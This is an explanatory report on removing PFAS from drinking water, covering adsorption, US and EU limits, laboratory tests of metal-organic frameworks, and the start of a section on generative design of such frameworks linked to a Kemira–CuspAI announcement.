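# How Kemira and CuspAI used generative AI to design materials for removing PFAS from water

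## PFAS in drinking water and how they are removed today

On 21 May 2026 Kemira, a Finnish maker of water-treatment chemicals, and CuspAI, a British company that applies AI to materials science, announced that they had used generative AI to design new porous crystals for removing the PFAS compounds PFOS, PFBS and GenX from water. According to their statement, which appears in full in Water Online's *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential To Remove 'Forever Chemicals'* (2026), they searched about 300 trillion possible structures and after six months had about 20 candidates for further development. The three compounds differ enough chemically that a filter that removes one well may remove another poorly, and the law also treats them differently.

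### The three target compounds

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are thousands of synthetic chemicals built on carbon chains in which fluorine replaces some or all of the hydrogen. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s because they withstand heat and chemical attack and repel water and stains. *A review of removal of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) lists non-stick cookware, fast-food wrappers, shampoos, paints and firefighting foams among the products that contain them.

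The carbon-fluorine bond makes PFAS useful, but it also makes them persist in the environment. Breaking it takes about 544 kilojoules per mole in PFOS, according to *Rapid and Reversible Capture of PFOS from Complex Water Matrices* (Yang and Yu, 2026). Nothing in a river, an aquifer or an ordinary treatment plant breaks the bond at a useful rate, which is why PFAS are called "forever chemicals". Some of them also build up in blood, liver and kidneys. The studies behind the US Environmental Protection Agency's proposed rule, *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026), link exposure above certain levels to cancers, liver damage, and harm to the immune system and the developing fetus.

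The PFAS at issue here have a fluorinated tail that repels water and an acid group at one end that dissolves readily. In water, the acid group loses a hydrogen ion, which leaves the molecule negatively charged. The pKa of PFOS, the pH at which half the molecules have lost their hydrogen ion, is about −3.3 in Yang and Yu but 3.27 in Lee and colleagues. The difference hardly matters for water treatment because drinking water has a pH near 7, far above both values, so practically all the PFOS in it is charged.

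PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonate) has eight carbons, all bonded to fluorine, and a sulfonate group as its charged head. The molecule is 1.36 nanometres long and weighs about 500 grams per mole. PFBS (perfluorobutane sulfonate), which manufacturers adopted as a substitute for PFOS, has the same head on a four-carbon tail and weighs about 300 grams per mole. GenX, also called HFPO-DA, is a substitute for the eight-carbon acid PFOA. Its six carbons include a small fluorinated branch, next to an oxygen atom that interrupts the chain. Its head is a carboxylate instead of a sulfonate.

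These differences affect how readily the molecules attach to surfaces. The long tail of PFOS gives it a strong tendency to leave water for almost any less watery material, such as sediment, a protein in blood or a grain of carbon. PFBS and GenX stay dissolved more readily, so they travel further with groundwater, and the methods that capture PFOS remove them less effectively.

### What four parts per trillion means

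Regulators measure PFAS in nanograms per litre. Since a litre of water weighs a kilogram, one nanogram per litre is one part per trillion (ppt) by mass. One part per billion is 1,000 ppt. The US limit for PFOS is 4 ppt.

Counting molecules makes the figure easier to grasp. At 500 grams per mole, 4 nanograms of PFOS is 8 × 10⁻¹² moles. A litre of water contains about 55.5 moles of water. Dividing the second number by the first gives 6.9 × 10¹², so there is roughly one PFOS molecule for every 7 trillion water molecules. (The litre still holds nearly 5 trillion PFOS molecules, which is why laboratories can detect them at all.)

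Rivers and reservoirs commonly contain a few milligrams per litre of natural organic matter, the brown residue of decayed plants. That is about a million times the mass of PFOS in water at the limit. Chloride, sulfate and other negative ions are usually even more plentiful. A material for removing PFAS therefore needs selectivity, meaning that it binds PFAS more readily than other dissolved substances, at least as much as it needs the capacity to hold PFAS.

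### Adsorption, capacity and breakthrough

Most PFAS treatment relies on adsorption, in which dissolved molecules stick to the surface of a solid or the inside of its pores. This depends mainly on two forces. Water molecules bond better to one another than to a PFAS molecule's fluorinated tail, so the tail tends to settle against surfaces that also repel water. Positive charges on a surface also attract the molecule's negative head.

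The capacity of an adsorbent is the mass of a substance that one gram of it holds once uptake and release have come into balance. It is not a fixed number, because it depends on how much of the substance remains in the water. A common description is the Langmuir equation:

q = Qmax × K × C / (1 + K × C)

Here q is the amount held per gram, C the concentration left in the water, Qmax the amount held when every site is full, and K a measure of how strongly the sites bind. When C is large, q approaches Qmax. When C is very small, the denominator is close to 1, so q is about Qmax × K × C.

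PFAS concentrations in drinking water are very low, but most published capacities come from tests at high concentrations. Yang and Yu fitted this equation to PFOS on an iron-based adsorbent at 25 °C and found a Qmax of 802 milligrams per gram and a K of 0.51 litres per milligram. At 4 ng/L, the equation gives a capacity of about 0.0016 milligrams per gram, roughly one part in 490,000 of Qmax. At that capacity, one gram could clean about 410 litres of water, whereas dividing 802 milligrams by 4 ng/L would give 200 million litres.

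The figure of 410 is illustrative and unsuitable for designing a plant. The tests started at 2 to 400 milligrams of PFOS per litre, at least half a million times the US limit, and Yang and Yu write that performance at nanogram levels needs to be measured directly. But for any adsorbent that follows the equation, a large maximum capacity is of little use at trace concentrations unless the binding is also strong.

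In a treatment works, water usually flows through a tall vessel filled with adsorbent. The layers nearest the inlet fill with PFAS first, and the boundary between full and fresh material moves slowly towards the outlet. The treated water contains almost no PFAS until this boundary reaches the outlet. The concentration there then begins to rise, which engineers call breakthrough, and the operator has to replace or regenerate the adsorbent before the concentration passes the limit.

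Operators express bed life in bed volumes, the volume of water treated divided by the volume the adsorbent occupies. If water spends ten minutes in the bed, calculated as though the vessel were empty, 144 bed volumes pass through each day and about 52,600 in a year. At that rate, a bed that lasts 50,000 bed volumes needs changing about once a year, and one that lasts 10,000 needs changing after ten weeks. The life of carbon beds used for PFAS varies at least that much, depending on the water and on which compound the operator has to remove.

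Short-chain compounds reach the filter's outlet first. At trace levels, the volume of water that one gram can clean is Qmax × K, so a compound with a tenth of that product reaches the outlet after a tenth as much water. Yang and Yu tested eight PFAS in one solution, each at half a milligram per litre except PFOS, and found that uptake rose with chain length. It was lowest for a four-carbon carboxylic acid, slightly higher for PFBS, and highest for PFOS and a nine-carbon acid. GenX fell below the trend, which they attribute to its branch and ether oxygen disrupting the way straight tails pack together. Lee and colleagues report a wider gap on a different material, iron oxide on a carbon support, which held 139 milligrams of PFOA per gram but only 11.8 of GenX. Both results come from stirred vessels at high concentrations, so they are better evidence for the order of breakthrough than for any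 particular ratio.

Competition for binding sites makes the problem worse in a working filter. As strongly binding PFOS moves down the bed, it displaces PFBS back into the water. For a while, the water leaving the filter can contain more PFBS than the water entering it.

### Carbon, resin and membranes

Granular activated carbon (GAC) consists of millimetre-sized grains that manufacturers make by heating coal, coconut shell or wood until it is full of pores. A gram has an internal surface of the order of a thousand square metres. Most of that surface repels water, so PFAS with long fluorinated tails stick to it well. GAC is fairly cheap, and water companies have used it for decades to remove pesticides and bad tastes. Used grains can be regenerated in a furnace, which burns off what they have collected. Kemira already has a carbon regeneration business. In their statement, the companies call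 GAC the leading technology for removing PFAS, and the EPA expects most affected US utilities to choose either carbon or ion exchange.

Granular activated carbon (GAC) is slow and unselective. Yang and Yu cite 4 to 80 hours for carbon to reach equilibrium with PFOS, but water spends only minutes in a filter, so PFAS begins to leak past while much of the pore space deep inside each grain is still largely unused. Carbon also adsorbs natural organic matter as readily as PFAS. When Yang and Yu added 50 milligrams per litre of humic acid, a standard stand-in for that organic matter, the capacity of GAC for PFOS fell by 64%. That is more humic acid than most drinking-water sources contain, but the test started with 5 milligrams of PFOS per litre, so there was only ten times as much humic acid as PFOS by mass. In a real source the ratio of organic matter to PFOS may be nearer a million to one, and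 the test does not show how much capacity would remain there.

Ion-exchange resins are plastic beads with positive charges fixed to them. Each charge starts out paired with a harmless negative ion, usually chloride. A PFAS ion replaces the chloride, and its tail then lies against the plastic, which strengthens the hold. Because resins attract PFAS partly by charge, they tend to remove short sulfonates such as PFBS better than carbon does, and they need less contact time and smaller vessels. However, sulfate and nitrate compete for the same charges. Yang and Yu write that resins have a higher capacity than carbon but are costly and take several steps to regenerate. Many drinking water utilities throw the resin away after one use instead of regenerating it.

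Reverse osmosis uses high-pressure pumps to force water through a dense polymer membrane that holds back most dissolved molecules according to their size and charge. Nanofiltration works the same way with a looser membrane. Neither method has a bed to fill up, so there is no breakthrough, and a tight membrane stops short-chain PFAS as well as long-chain PFAS. The rejected PFAS leaves in a more concentrated side stream, which is commonly a tenth to a quarter of the incoming water. The pumps use a lot of electricity, and organic matter fouls the membrane.

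All of these methods move PFAS from a large volume of water into a smaller amount of carbon, resin or brine without destroying them. That material then has to be treated or disposed of.

EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) restates the agency's modeled estimate that its 2024 limits on PFOA, PFOS and PFHxS (a six-carbon sulfonate) would cost $1.549 billion a year nationally, in 2022 dollars. Nearly all of that comes from PFOA and PFOS, which have eight carbons each. PFHxS adds only $11.6 million because water that contains it usually contains PFOA or PFOS too. EPA expected 212 water systems to treat for PFHxS along with PFOA or PFOS, and three to treat for PFHxS alone. A rougher calculation suggests that also covering GenX, PFBS and PFNA (a nine-carbon acid) would raise the total by about 5%, but EPA warns that this figure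 relies on state data extrapolated to the whole country.

Individual utilities can differ greatly from an average of that kind. Where GenX is the main contaminant, for instance downstream of a factory that uses it, a utility has to remove the carbon when GenX breaks through, even if the carbon could keep stopping PFOS for months. That utility's costs depend heavily on which compounds the law covers.

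### The US limits and the dispute over them

EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water in April 2024. PFOA and PFOS each have a maximum of 4 ppt. PFHxS, PFNA and GenX each have a maximum of 10 ppt. PFBS has no limit of its own, since EPA put off a decision on regulating it individually, and it counts only as part of a mixture. For water that contains at least two of those last four compounds, the rule adds up a Hazard Index, with concentrations in ppt:

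PFHxS/10 + PFNA/10 + GenX/10 + PFBS/2,000

The sum, rounded to a whole number, must not exceed 1. Water with 8 ppt of GenX and 1,600 ppt of PFBS scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, which rounds to 2 and breaks the rule, although the GenX alone would have passed. Because of the divisors, it takes 200 times as much PFBS as GenX to add the same amount to the index.

Many utilities need to reduce PFAS in their water. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, reports federal monitoring results for 10,129 water systems from January 2023 to June 2026. In 1,147 of them, at least one sampling average for PFOA or PFOS exceeded the 4 ppt limit. Those systems serve about 54.7 million people, though some of them may not have drunk water above the limit.

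In May 2025, under a new administration, EPA said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, give utilities until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet them, and withdraw its limits on other PFAS. It tried to make these changes first through the courts and then through new rules.

Water utilities and chemical companies had already sued over the 2024 limits in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. In September 2025 EPA asked that court to strike down the four limits it no longer wanted. The judges refused in January 2026, finding the merits "not so clear as to warrant summary action", according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Bid to Drop Four PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026). (Bloomberg Law and National Law Review both date the order 21 January. The timeline in *PFAS in Drinking Water*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, gives 12 January, which appears to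 be an error.) EPA then asked the court to split off the four disputed limits and put that part of the case on hold, but the court refused this too on 19 March.

On 18 May 2026, three days before Kemira and CuspAI's announcement, EPA proposed two rules. One would keep the 4 ppt limits for PFOA and PFOS but let utilities apply for an exemption until 26 April 2031. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a system with an exemption and levels at or above 12 ppt would have to take at least two interim measures, such as handing out certified filters. The other rule would remove the limits for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX, along with the Hazard Index, which would leave PFBS with no federal drinking-water limit.

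EPA's argument for the second proposal is purely procedural. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to determine first that a contaminant needs regulating and then propose a limit, but it allows the proposal to appear "concurrent with the determination to regulate". In 2023 EPA interpreted that phrase to include a preliminary determination, so it published its preliminary determinations and proposed limits for these compounds on the same day. It now says that only a final determination counts, which would mean the public lost one of two rounds of comment.

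The Act also requires any revision of a standard to maintain or increase the protection of health, which is a second obstacle to withdrawing the limits. EPA argues that withdrawing an unlawful rule is not a revision, and that because no compliance deadline has passed, the proposal should be compared with having no limit at all. The second argument looks weaker, because the same reasoning would let an agency cancel almost any standard shortly before it took effect. Twenty-six Democratic senators wrote to EPA in August that the proposals break the Act and lack scientific support. EPA has not withdrawn its health findings, and it acknowledges on its web page *EPA's Proposed PFAS Rescission Rule* that a new review could lead to stricter limits.

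Public comment closed on 20 July, and the court heard oral argument in the lawsuit on 18 September. NRDC, an environmental group that takes part in the case, expects a ruling 6 to 12 months after argument, which would be between March and September 2027 (*What to Expect in Key EPA Cases on PFAS and Lead*). The suit challenges all six standards, including the one for PFOS, which EPA continues to defend. Jones reports that EPA had finalised neither proposal as of 21 November 2026. The 2024 limits therefore formally remain in place, with a compliance date of April 2029.

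### The European limits

The European Union limits PFAS as a group. Its recast Drinking Water Directive, adopted in 2020, requires member states to meet PFAS limits from 12 January 2026 and offers two measures. "Sum of PFAS" adds up 20 named compounds and has a limit of 100 ng/L. "PFAS Total" is meant to cover all PFAS and has a limit of 500 ng/L. Member states may apply either or both, and may set stricter limits. Denmark, for example, allows only 2 ng/L for the sum of PFOA, PFOS, PFNA and PFHxS.

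The 20 compounds are the straight-chain carboxylic and sulfonic acids with 4 to 13 carbons, ten of each. They include PFOS and PFBS. Only "PFAS Total" would cover GenX, which has an ether oxygen and is not among the 20.

| Compound | US limit of 2024 | EPA's proposal of May 2026 | In the EU sum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | 4 ppt | Keep; up to two more years on application | Yes |
| PFOS | 4 ppt | Keep; up to two more years on application | Yes |
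| PFHxS | 10 ppt, and in the mixture index | Remove | Yes |
| PFNA | 10 ppt, and in the mixture index | Remove | Yes |
| GenX | 10 ppt, and in the mixture index | Remove | No |
| PFBS | Mixture index only | Remove | Yes |

The EU limit on the sum of PFAS is looser than any US limit on a single compound. Water with 90 ng/L of PFOS and no other PFAS would meet the EU limit but exceed the US limit more than twentyfold. The EU rule is stricter on PFBS, because each nanogram counts as much toward the 100 ng/L total as a nanogram of PFOS. A European utility may therefore have reason to buy a material that removes PFBS better than carbon does, regardless of what US regulators decide. The legal pressure to remove GenX is much less certain. If EPA completes its withdrawal, GenX will have no federal limit in the United States, and in Europe it will count only where a country has chosen to apply "PFAS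 Total".

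## Metal-organic frameworks as PFAS adsorbents: the laboratory evidence

PFBS and GenX break through carbon filters early. For about ten years, chemists have looked for a better adsorbent among metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals made of metal nodes joined by organic linkers. Some MOFs can adsorb more than their own weight in PFAS, while Yang and Yu cite a capacity of 150 milligrams of PFOS per gram for activated carbon. But the record capacities were measured in water with about a million times more PFAS than a typical polluted source, and tests at lower concentrations have been much less successful.

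### Nodes, linkers and networks

A node is a metal ion or a small cluster of metal and oxygen atoms. A linker is a rigid organic molecule with a group at each end that bonds to metal, most often a carboxylate. The network pattern, or topology, determines how many linkers attach to each node and in which directions they point.

Much of the PFAS work builds on a zirconium MOF called UiO-66. Its node contains six zirconium atoms, and its linker is terephthalic acid, a benzene ring with an acid group at either end. A linker connects each node to each of its twelve nearest neighbours, and the nodes have the same arrangement as the atoms in copper. The cages between the nodes are about 0.8 and 1.1 nanometres across, according to Lee and colleagues.

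Replacing the single benzene ring in the linker with a row of three produces UiO-68, in which the nodes connect in the same pattern but sit further apart. Bicchierai, Trifoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Metal–Organic Frameworks Built with Selenophene-Based Trimers for Perfluoroalkyl Substances Removal*, calculate a diameter of about 1.6 nanometres for its larger cages. Chemists tune MOF pores mainly by changing the linker's length in this way. They can also change the metal, attach fluorine atoms or amine groups to the linkers, or swap the small molecules that sit on the nodes. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Metal–Organic Frameworks, Covalent Organic Frameworks, and Metal–Covalent Organic Frameworks*, give openings of about 0.34 nanometres for the zinc MOF ZIF-8 and cages of about 3 nanometres for the chromium MOF MIL-101. For comparison, a PFOS molecule is 1.36 nanometres long.

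Pore size does not fully explain how well a MOF removes PFAS. Lee and colleagues describe a trial of three MOFs in contaminated groundwater, in which the wide-channelled NU-1000 removed 58% of the negatively charged PFAS and UiO-66 only 2%. UiO-66 removed 95% of the uncharged PFAS from the same water, so its narrow openings (about 0.7 nanometres) are probably not the only reason it removed so little of the charged PFAS. ZIF-8 removed less than 10% overall.

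The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) gave that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Susumu Kitagawa of Kyoto University, Richard Robson of the University of Melbourne and Omar Yaghi of the University of California, Berkeley, for developing metal-organic frameworks, a "new form of molecular architecture". The prize recognised the general method of building with metal ions as corners and long organic molecules as struts. The uses the Academy lists include capturing carbon dioxide, storing toxic gases and harvesting water from desert air. In water treatment, by contrast, the pores are already full of water, which the PFAS has to displace.

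### What holds a PFAS molecule in the pores

Most linkers contain benzene rings, which repel water, so a fluorinated tail sticks to them much as it does to carbon. Fluorine on the framework strengthens this attraction. MOF-808, another zirconium MOF, has only six linkers per node, which leaves room on the node for small acid ions. Lee and colleagues report that filling that room with trifluoroacetate, a two-carbon ion with three fluorine atoms, raised the uptake of a six-carbon PFAS acid by 66% and of the four-carbon acid PFBA by 33%.

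A framework attracts the negative head more strongly in acidic water, because its surface gains hydrogen ions and becomes more positive. In alkaline water it loses them, and the attraction weakens. The surface of Yang and Yu's iron MOF switches from positive to negative as pH rises past 6.2. The MOF took up about 630 milligrams of PFOS per gram at pH 5 to 6 but only 150 at pH 11. Most tap water has a pH of 7 to 8, at which the MOF's surface is negative and therefore less favourable for adsorption.

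Anion exchange works in a MOF as it does in a resin, except that the small negative ions PFAS replaces are on the metal nodes. Mikel, Berens and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Charge Compensating Anions on the Adsorption of Perfluorobutanesulfonate in MOF-808*, tested this with PFBS and four versions of MOF-808 that differed mainly in those ions. They shook about 10 milligrams of each version in 10 millilitres of water containing 500 milligrams of PFBS per litre. The formate version held 95 milligrams of PFBS per gram, the acetate version 139, the trifluoroacetate version 263 and the chloride version 372. All four reached equilibrium within 50 minutes. PFBS uptake rose with the number of small ions that left the nodes, as expected from anion exchange.

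With the trifluoroacetate version, they could track PFBS leaving the water as trifluoroacetate entered it. Trifluoroacetate has a fully fluorinated carbon, so it is itself a PFAS under the definition that Mikel and colleagues use, and a filter that relied on this exchange would swap one PFAS for another. Chloride is harmless at these levels, and the chloride version also worked best.

Coordination is a direct bond between an oxygen atom of the head group and a metal atom that has a free position. In *Efficient Capture of Short‐ and Long‐Chain PFAS from Water*, Grancha, García‐Atienza and colleagues (2025) looked for this bond in a copper MOF whose linker derives from the amino acid histidine. They soaked crystals in PFAS solutions for seven days and located the captured molecules by X-ray diffraction. The nearest oxygen atom of PFBA was 0.247 nanometres from a copper atom. For PFOS the distance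 was 0.290 nanometres, which is long for a copper-oxygen bond and suggests that the bond is weak. Fluorine atoms in the tails of both molecules were also close to nitrogen atoms in the channel walls.

Chemists can deliberately add metal sites to a framework. Marugán-Benito, Vlachos and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically Precise Engineering of Synergistic Binding Sites in a Zirconium Metal–Organic Framework*, heated MOF-808 with iron acetate in methanol, which attached pairs of iron atoms to the zirconium nodes. They calculated a binding free energy for PFOA of −89 kilojoules per mole at a zirconium site and −36 at an iron site, so PFOA binds more weakly to the iron. However, the iron strengthened the binding at zirconium. The calculated energy for two PFOA molecules was −152 kilojoules per mole without iron and about −190 with it.

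PFBS has the same head as PFOS, so it can still bind through charge, exchange and coordination, but its shorter tail makes much less contact with the pore wall. Sulfate, chloride and phosphate can occupy the same binding sites, and the short tail gives PFBS little advantage over them. A framework for short-chain PFAS therefore probably needs a charged or metal site for the head right beside a water-repelling pocket for the tail. The channels of the copper-histidine MOF come fairly close to this.

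GenX could bind to the same sites through its carboxylate head, but there is little evidence that it does. It was not among the 17 compounds in Grancha and colleagues' study or the six in Bicchierai and colleagues' study. Some of the better GenX results that Yu and colleagues list are for covalent organic frameworks, which are related crystals without metal nodes. One of these, with amine groups in its pores, held 200 milligrams of GenX per gram.

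### Tests at milligrams per litre

Yang and Yu made their iron MOF in one step from iron chloride and terephthalic acid. They added 5 milligrams of PFOS per litre to six kinds of water, then stirred each with 0.3 grams of the MOF per litre for an hour. The MOF removed 99.2% of the PFOS from ultrapure water and more than 96% from tap water and groundwater. It removed 88.3% from simulated firefighting-foam wastewater, which also contained more than 20 milligrams per litre of other PFAS.

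Humic acid at 50 milligrams per litre reduced the MOF's capacity by about 9%. The 64% loss reported for activated carbon comes from earlier literature, not from a side-by-side test by the researchers. Chloride, nitrate, sulfate and bicarbonate each reduced the MOF's capacity by at most 15%, even at 50 millimoles per litre. Phosphate reduced it by 45%, which the researchers attribute to phosphate bonding to the metal.

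The adsorbent was nearly empty in most of these tests, which may make the results look more robust than they are. Five milligrams of PFOS on 0.3 grams of MOF is 17 milligrams per gram, about 2% of the maximum, so competing ions could take many sites and still leave enough for the PFOS. In the reuse test, which had the same light load, removal fell from 99.2% to 85.8% over seven cycles, although Yang and Yu washed the MOF with methanol containing 1% ammonium chloride after each use. Even the cleanest water in the six-water comparison contained 40 micrograms of PFOS per litre after treatment, ten thousand times the US limit.

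Marugán-Benito and colleagues started with a much higher concentration, 100 milligrams of PFOA per litre, and used half as much adsorbent. Plain MOF-808 removed 30% of the PFOA. The iron-modified version removed all the PFOA that their fluorine measurements could detect, 84% of it within 30 seconds and the rest within ten minutes. It performed equally well in eight successive uses, washed with only water and acetone. At about 1,000 milligrams of PFOA per litre, it adsorbed 2,081 milligrams per gram, about twice its own weight, and a Langmuir fit gives an estimated maximum of 3,120 milligrams per gram.

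None of eight common ions had much effect on PFOA removal when added at 0.3 to 0.8 millimoles per litre. At ten times those concentrations, sulfate on its own cut removal to 31% and aluminium cut it to 20%. Even the harsher test had at most about 33 sulfate ions for each PFOA molecule, whereas tap water with 30 milligrams of sulfate per litre and PFOA at the US limit has about 30 million.

### Tests at micrograms per litre

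In a second test, more relevant to drinking water than the record capacity, Marugán-Benito and colleagues spiked deionised water with a mixture of PFAS at 250 micrograms per litre each. The iron-modified MOF removed 93% of the PFOS and between 33% and 67% of the PFOA and the other compounds with seven or fewer fully fluorinated carbons. It had removed all the PFOA at 100 milligrams per litre, but left at least a third of it at a concentration 400 times lower, even in water without salts or organic matter.

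The Langmuir equation predicts the opposite. At a fixed dose, an adsorbent that follows it removes a larger share as the concentration falls, because more of its sites are free. Competition within the mixture and any difference in dose may explain part of the gap. Crowding may also contribute, because at high concentrations the exposed tails of PFAS molecules already on a surface make it easier for others to attach.

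Bicchierai and colleagues warn that such clustering inflates the removal figures in concentrated tests, and they say it begins at 10 to 1,000 micrograms per litre. Marugán-Benito and colleagues cite at least 3,460 milligrams per litre for PFOA clusters floating free in solution. Both figures could be right if clusters form on solid surfaces at much lower concentrations than in the water, but neither paper shows this happening inside the pores of its own material.

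The calculated energies are no better at predicting the result at trace concentrations. Taken at face value, −89 kilojoules per mole would mean practically complete capture at any concentration. But the modelled reaction releases a water molecule, which seems to require PFOA to still have its acidic hydrogen, and in neutral water nearly all PFOA has lost it. The calculation may still rank the binding sites correctly, but it does not give the concentration that a filter would reach.

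Grancha and colleagues packed 25 milligrams of the copper-histidine MOF into a small cartridge and passed 5 millilitres of water through it, containing all 17 PFAS at 10 micrograms per litre each. The water was in contact with the MOF for less than 30 seconds. The MOF removed 86% of the PFBS, 70% of the PFBA and all the measurable PFOS. Powdered activated carbon removed PFOS equally well, but only 1% of the PFBS and none of the PFBA. The MOF performed similarly in water from the river Turia in Valencia, so the organic matter and salts in the river water had little effect on removal. At pH 4 and pH 10, the MOF removed considerably less of the short-chain PFAS.

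This is the most encouraging result for PFBS among these studies, but it still leaves 1,400 nanograms per litre in the water. Reducing PFOS from 10 micrograms per litre to the US limit requires 99.96% removal. The reported figure of 100% has a relative standard deviation of almost 9%, so it is too imprecise to confirm that level of removal.

The cartridge also used a lot of MOF to treat very little water. Grancha and colleagues reused it 15 times, rinsing it with methanol and water between uses, and removal stayed at 100% for most of the compounds. In total, 25 milligrams of MOF treated 75 millilitres of water, or 3 litres per gram. A carbon bed that lasts 50,000 bed volumes treats about 100 litres per gram, assuming each millilitre of bed holds half a gram of carbon.

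Bicchierai and colleagues ran the test closest to real drinking water conditions. They replaced some of the linkers in UiO-68 with new ones built around selenophene, a ring containing a selenium atom, because selenium's large, easily distorted electron cloud might strengthen the contact with PFAS. They put 5 milligrams of each material into 10 millilitres of Bologna tap water containing six PFAS, each at 0.5 micrograms per litre, and waited 24 hours.

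The two new MOFs removed 8 to 12% of the PFOA and of the six-carbon sulfonate PFHxS, and 43 to 58% of the PFOS. One removed 91% of an eleven-carbon acid and the other 35%. Plain UiO-68 generally removed more of the long-chain compounds than either. The best result still left more than 200 nanograms of PFOS per litre in the water, over 50 times the US limit. The mixture contained no PFBS, and the paper reports no reuse test or separate trials with competing ions.

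All three materials carry trifluoroacetate on their nodes, left over from the synthesis. Bicchierai and colleagues rule out its release into the water, arguing that linker exchange in zirconium MOFs normally needs more than 80 °C. But Mikel and colleagues measured such a release at 25 °C in MOF-808, which has closely related nodes, so the three materials need to be tested directly for it.

### Capacity and the volume of water treated

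Removal percentages depend on how much adsorbent goes into the water, and they make it hard to see how much these materials differ. A better comparison is the number of litres one gram can clean, which at trace levels is Qmax × K. For a single test, it is the amount of PFAS held per gram divided by the concentration left in the water.

In ultrapure water, Yang and Yu's result works out at about 413 litres per gram. Their fitted equation gives 410, so it seems to hold at least down to 40 micrograms per litre. Matrix effects look much larger in litres per gram than in percentage removal. In tap water, removal fell from 99.2% to somewhere above 96%, which could mean a drop from 413 litres per gram to as few as 80.

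| Material | Compound | PFAS at the start | Water | Removal | Litres per gram (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron MOF, Yang and Yu | PFOS | 5 mg/L | Ultrapure | 99.2% | 413 |
| Same | PFOS | 5 mg/L | Tap and groundwater | Above 96% | Above 80 |
| Same | PFOS | 5 mg/L | Imitation foam-polluted water | 88.3% | 25 |
| MOF-808 with chloride, Mikel and colleagues | PFBS | 100–2,500 mg/L | Laboratory solution | Varies | 6.5, from the fit |
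| Selenophene MOFs, Bicchierai and colleagues | PFOS | 0.5 µg/L | Tap | 43–58% | 1.5–2.8 |
| Same | PFOA | 0.5 µg/L | Tap | 8–12% | 0.2–0.3 |

The PFBS row shows that a MOF with a high maximum capacity can still hold very little PFAS at low concentrations. With chloride on its nodes, MOF-808 has a fitted Qmax of 837 milligrams of PFBS per gram, which Mikel and colleagues call the highest known for any MOF. But K is only 0.0077 litres per milligram, so one gram cleans about 6.5 litres. At 100 nanograms per litre, the EU limit for the sum of 20 PFAS, a gram would hold about 0.65 micrograms of PFBS, less than a millionth of its maximum.

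Cited K values for short-chain PFAS on ion-exchange resins range from about 1 to 100. A resin with a K of 1 and a Qmax of only 100 milligrams per gram, an eighth of the MOF's capacity, would clean 100 litres of water per gram, about 15 times as much as the MOF.

A weakness of this estimate for MOF-808 is that the fit uses only solutions with at least 100 milligrams of PFBS per litre. A few unusually strong adsorption sites would barely affect results at those concentrations, but could adsorb most of the PFBS at trace levels. Detecting them requires measurements at nanograms per litre.

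### How water attacks the crystal

In most of these MOFs, each link is a bond between a metal atom and an oxygen atom of a carboxylate group. Water can also bond to the metal through its own oxygen atom. It displaces the carboxylate and gives it a hydrogen ion, which makes the linker less likely to reattach. A node stays in place if one link breaks, but once enough links break, the framework collapses, and metal and linker wash out into the water. Acid speeds this up by supplying hydrogen ions, and alkali by supplying hydroxide. Phosphate can do similar damage because it bonds strongly to zirconium and iron.

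Metal ions with a higher charge hold carboxylates more firmly, so zirconium (4+) holds them better than iron, chromium and aluminium (3+), which in turn hold them better than zinc and copper (2+). Having more links also makes a node less likely to come loose, and Bicchierai and colleagues attribute the water resistance of the UiO family to its twelve links per node.

The ranking by metal has exceptions. The copper-histidine MOF kept its diffraction pattern after 14 days in water at pH 4, 7 and 10, and Grancha and colleagues found no copper in the water from their capture tests. Fourteen days is short compared with the months a carbon bed spends in service. Yang and Yu's iron MOF lost about 0.1% of its iron per cycle, which put 29 to 45 micrograms of iron per litre into the treated water. It also lost 9% of its surface area over seven cycles.

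The selenophene MOFs belong to the family that should resist water best, but they lost some of their crystalline order in it. Even before that, 15 to 20% of their linkers were missing and some of the powder was not crystalline. The batch of plain UiO-68 that Bicchierai and colleagues started from had a surface area of 950 square metres per gram, a third of the 2,815 that another group had published for the same recipe. A description of node, linker and network omits such defects, as well as the small ions on the nodes, which changed PFBS uptake fourfold in MOF-808. Both remain uncertain for a framework that exists only as an ideal computed structure until someone makes it and tests it in water.

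## From screening known frameworks to generating new ones

Chemists have made more than 100,000 different MOFs, and computer programs have assembled millions more that nobody has made. Until about 2020, most of those programs followed fixed rules to join nodes and linkers from a list into known networks. Generative models instead learn from existing structures, and some can propose linkers, nodes or networks that aren't on any list. The most accurate model now produces MOF structures that pass the usual geometric checks nearly as often as the structures in its training data do. However, it mostly reproduces frameworks from that data, and few designs from any generative model have reached a laboratory.

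### Joining parts from a list

*The Rise of Generative AI for Metal-Organic Framework Design and Synthesis* (Duan, Nandy and colleagues, 2025) traces large-scale enumeration to the early 2010s. In this method, a program places a node at each junction of a network and a linker along each connection, then turns the pieces until their bonding points line up. A force field, a set of simple formulas for the energy of the atoms, then relaxes the structure. Wilmer and colleagues built a database of hypothetical MOFs this way and searched it for materials that store a lot of methane. Chemists later made some of the top candidates from such searches and confirmed that they adsorb gas.

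With 100 nodes, 1,000 networks and 10,000 linkers, there are a billion possible combinations. Allowing two different linkers in each framework raises the total to about 5 trillion, although many of these would not fit together. *Mofasa* (Šimkus, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 screening of trillions of MOFs for methane storage, so a design space of that size does not in itself require generative AI.

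Enumeration can only combine parts that are already on its list. *MOFDiff* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) argues that fixed lists of parts and networks may exclude the best materials for some uses. Genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning made searching the combinations more efficient, but they still used the same parts.

The first generative models for MOFs removed only some of these restrictions. GHP-MOFassemble, described in a review by Duan and colleagues, generated linkers and kept everything else fixed. It built more than 12,000 new linkers from 540 molecular fragments common in good carbon dioxide adsorbents, then inserted them into a simple cubic network with a few standard metal nodes. This produced about 120,000 hypothetical MOFs, none of which had been made by the time of the review.

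### How a diffusion model produces a crystal

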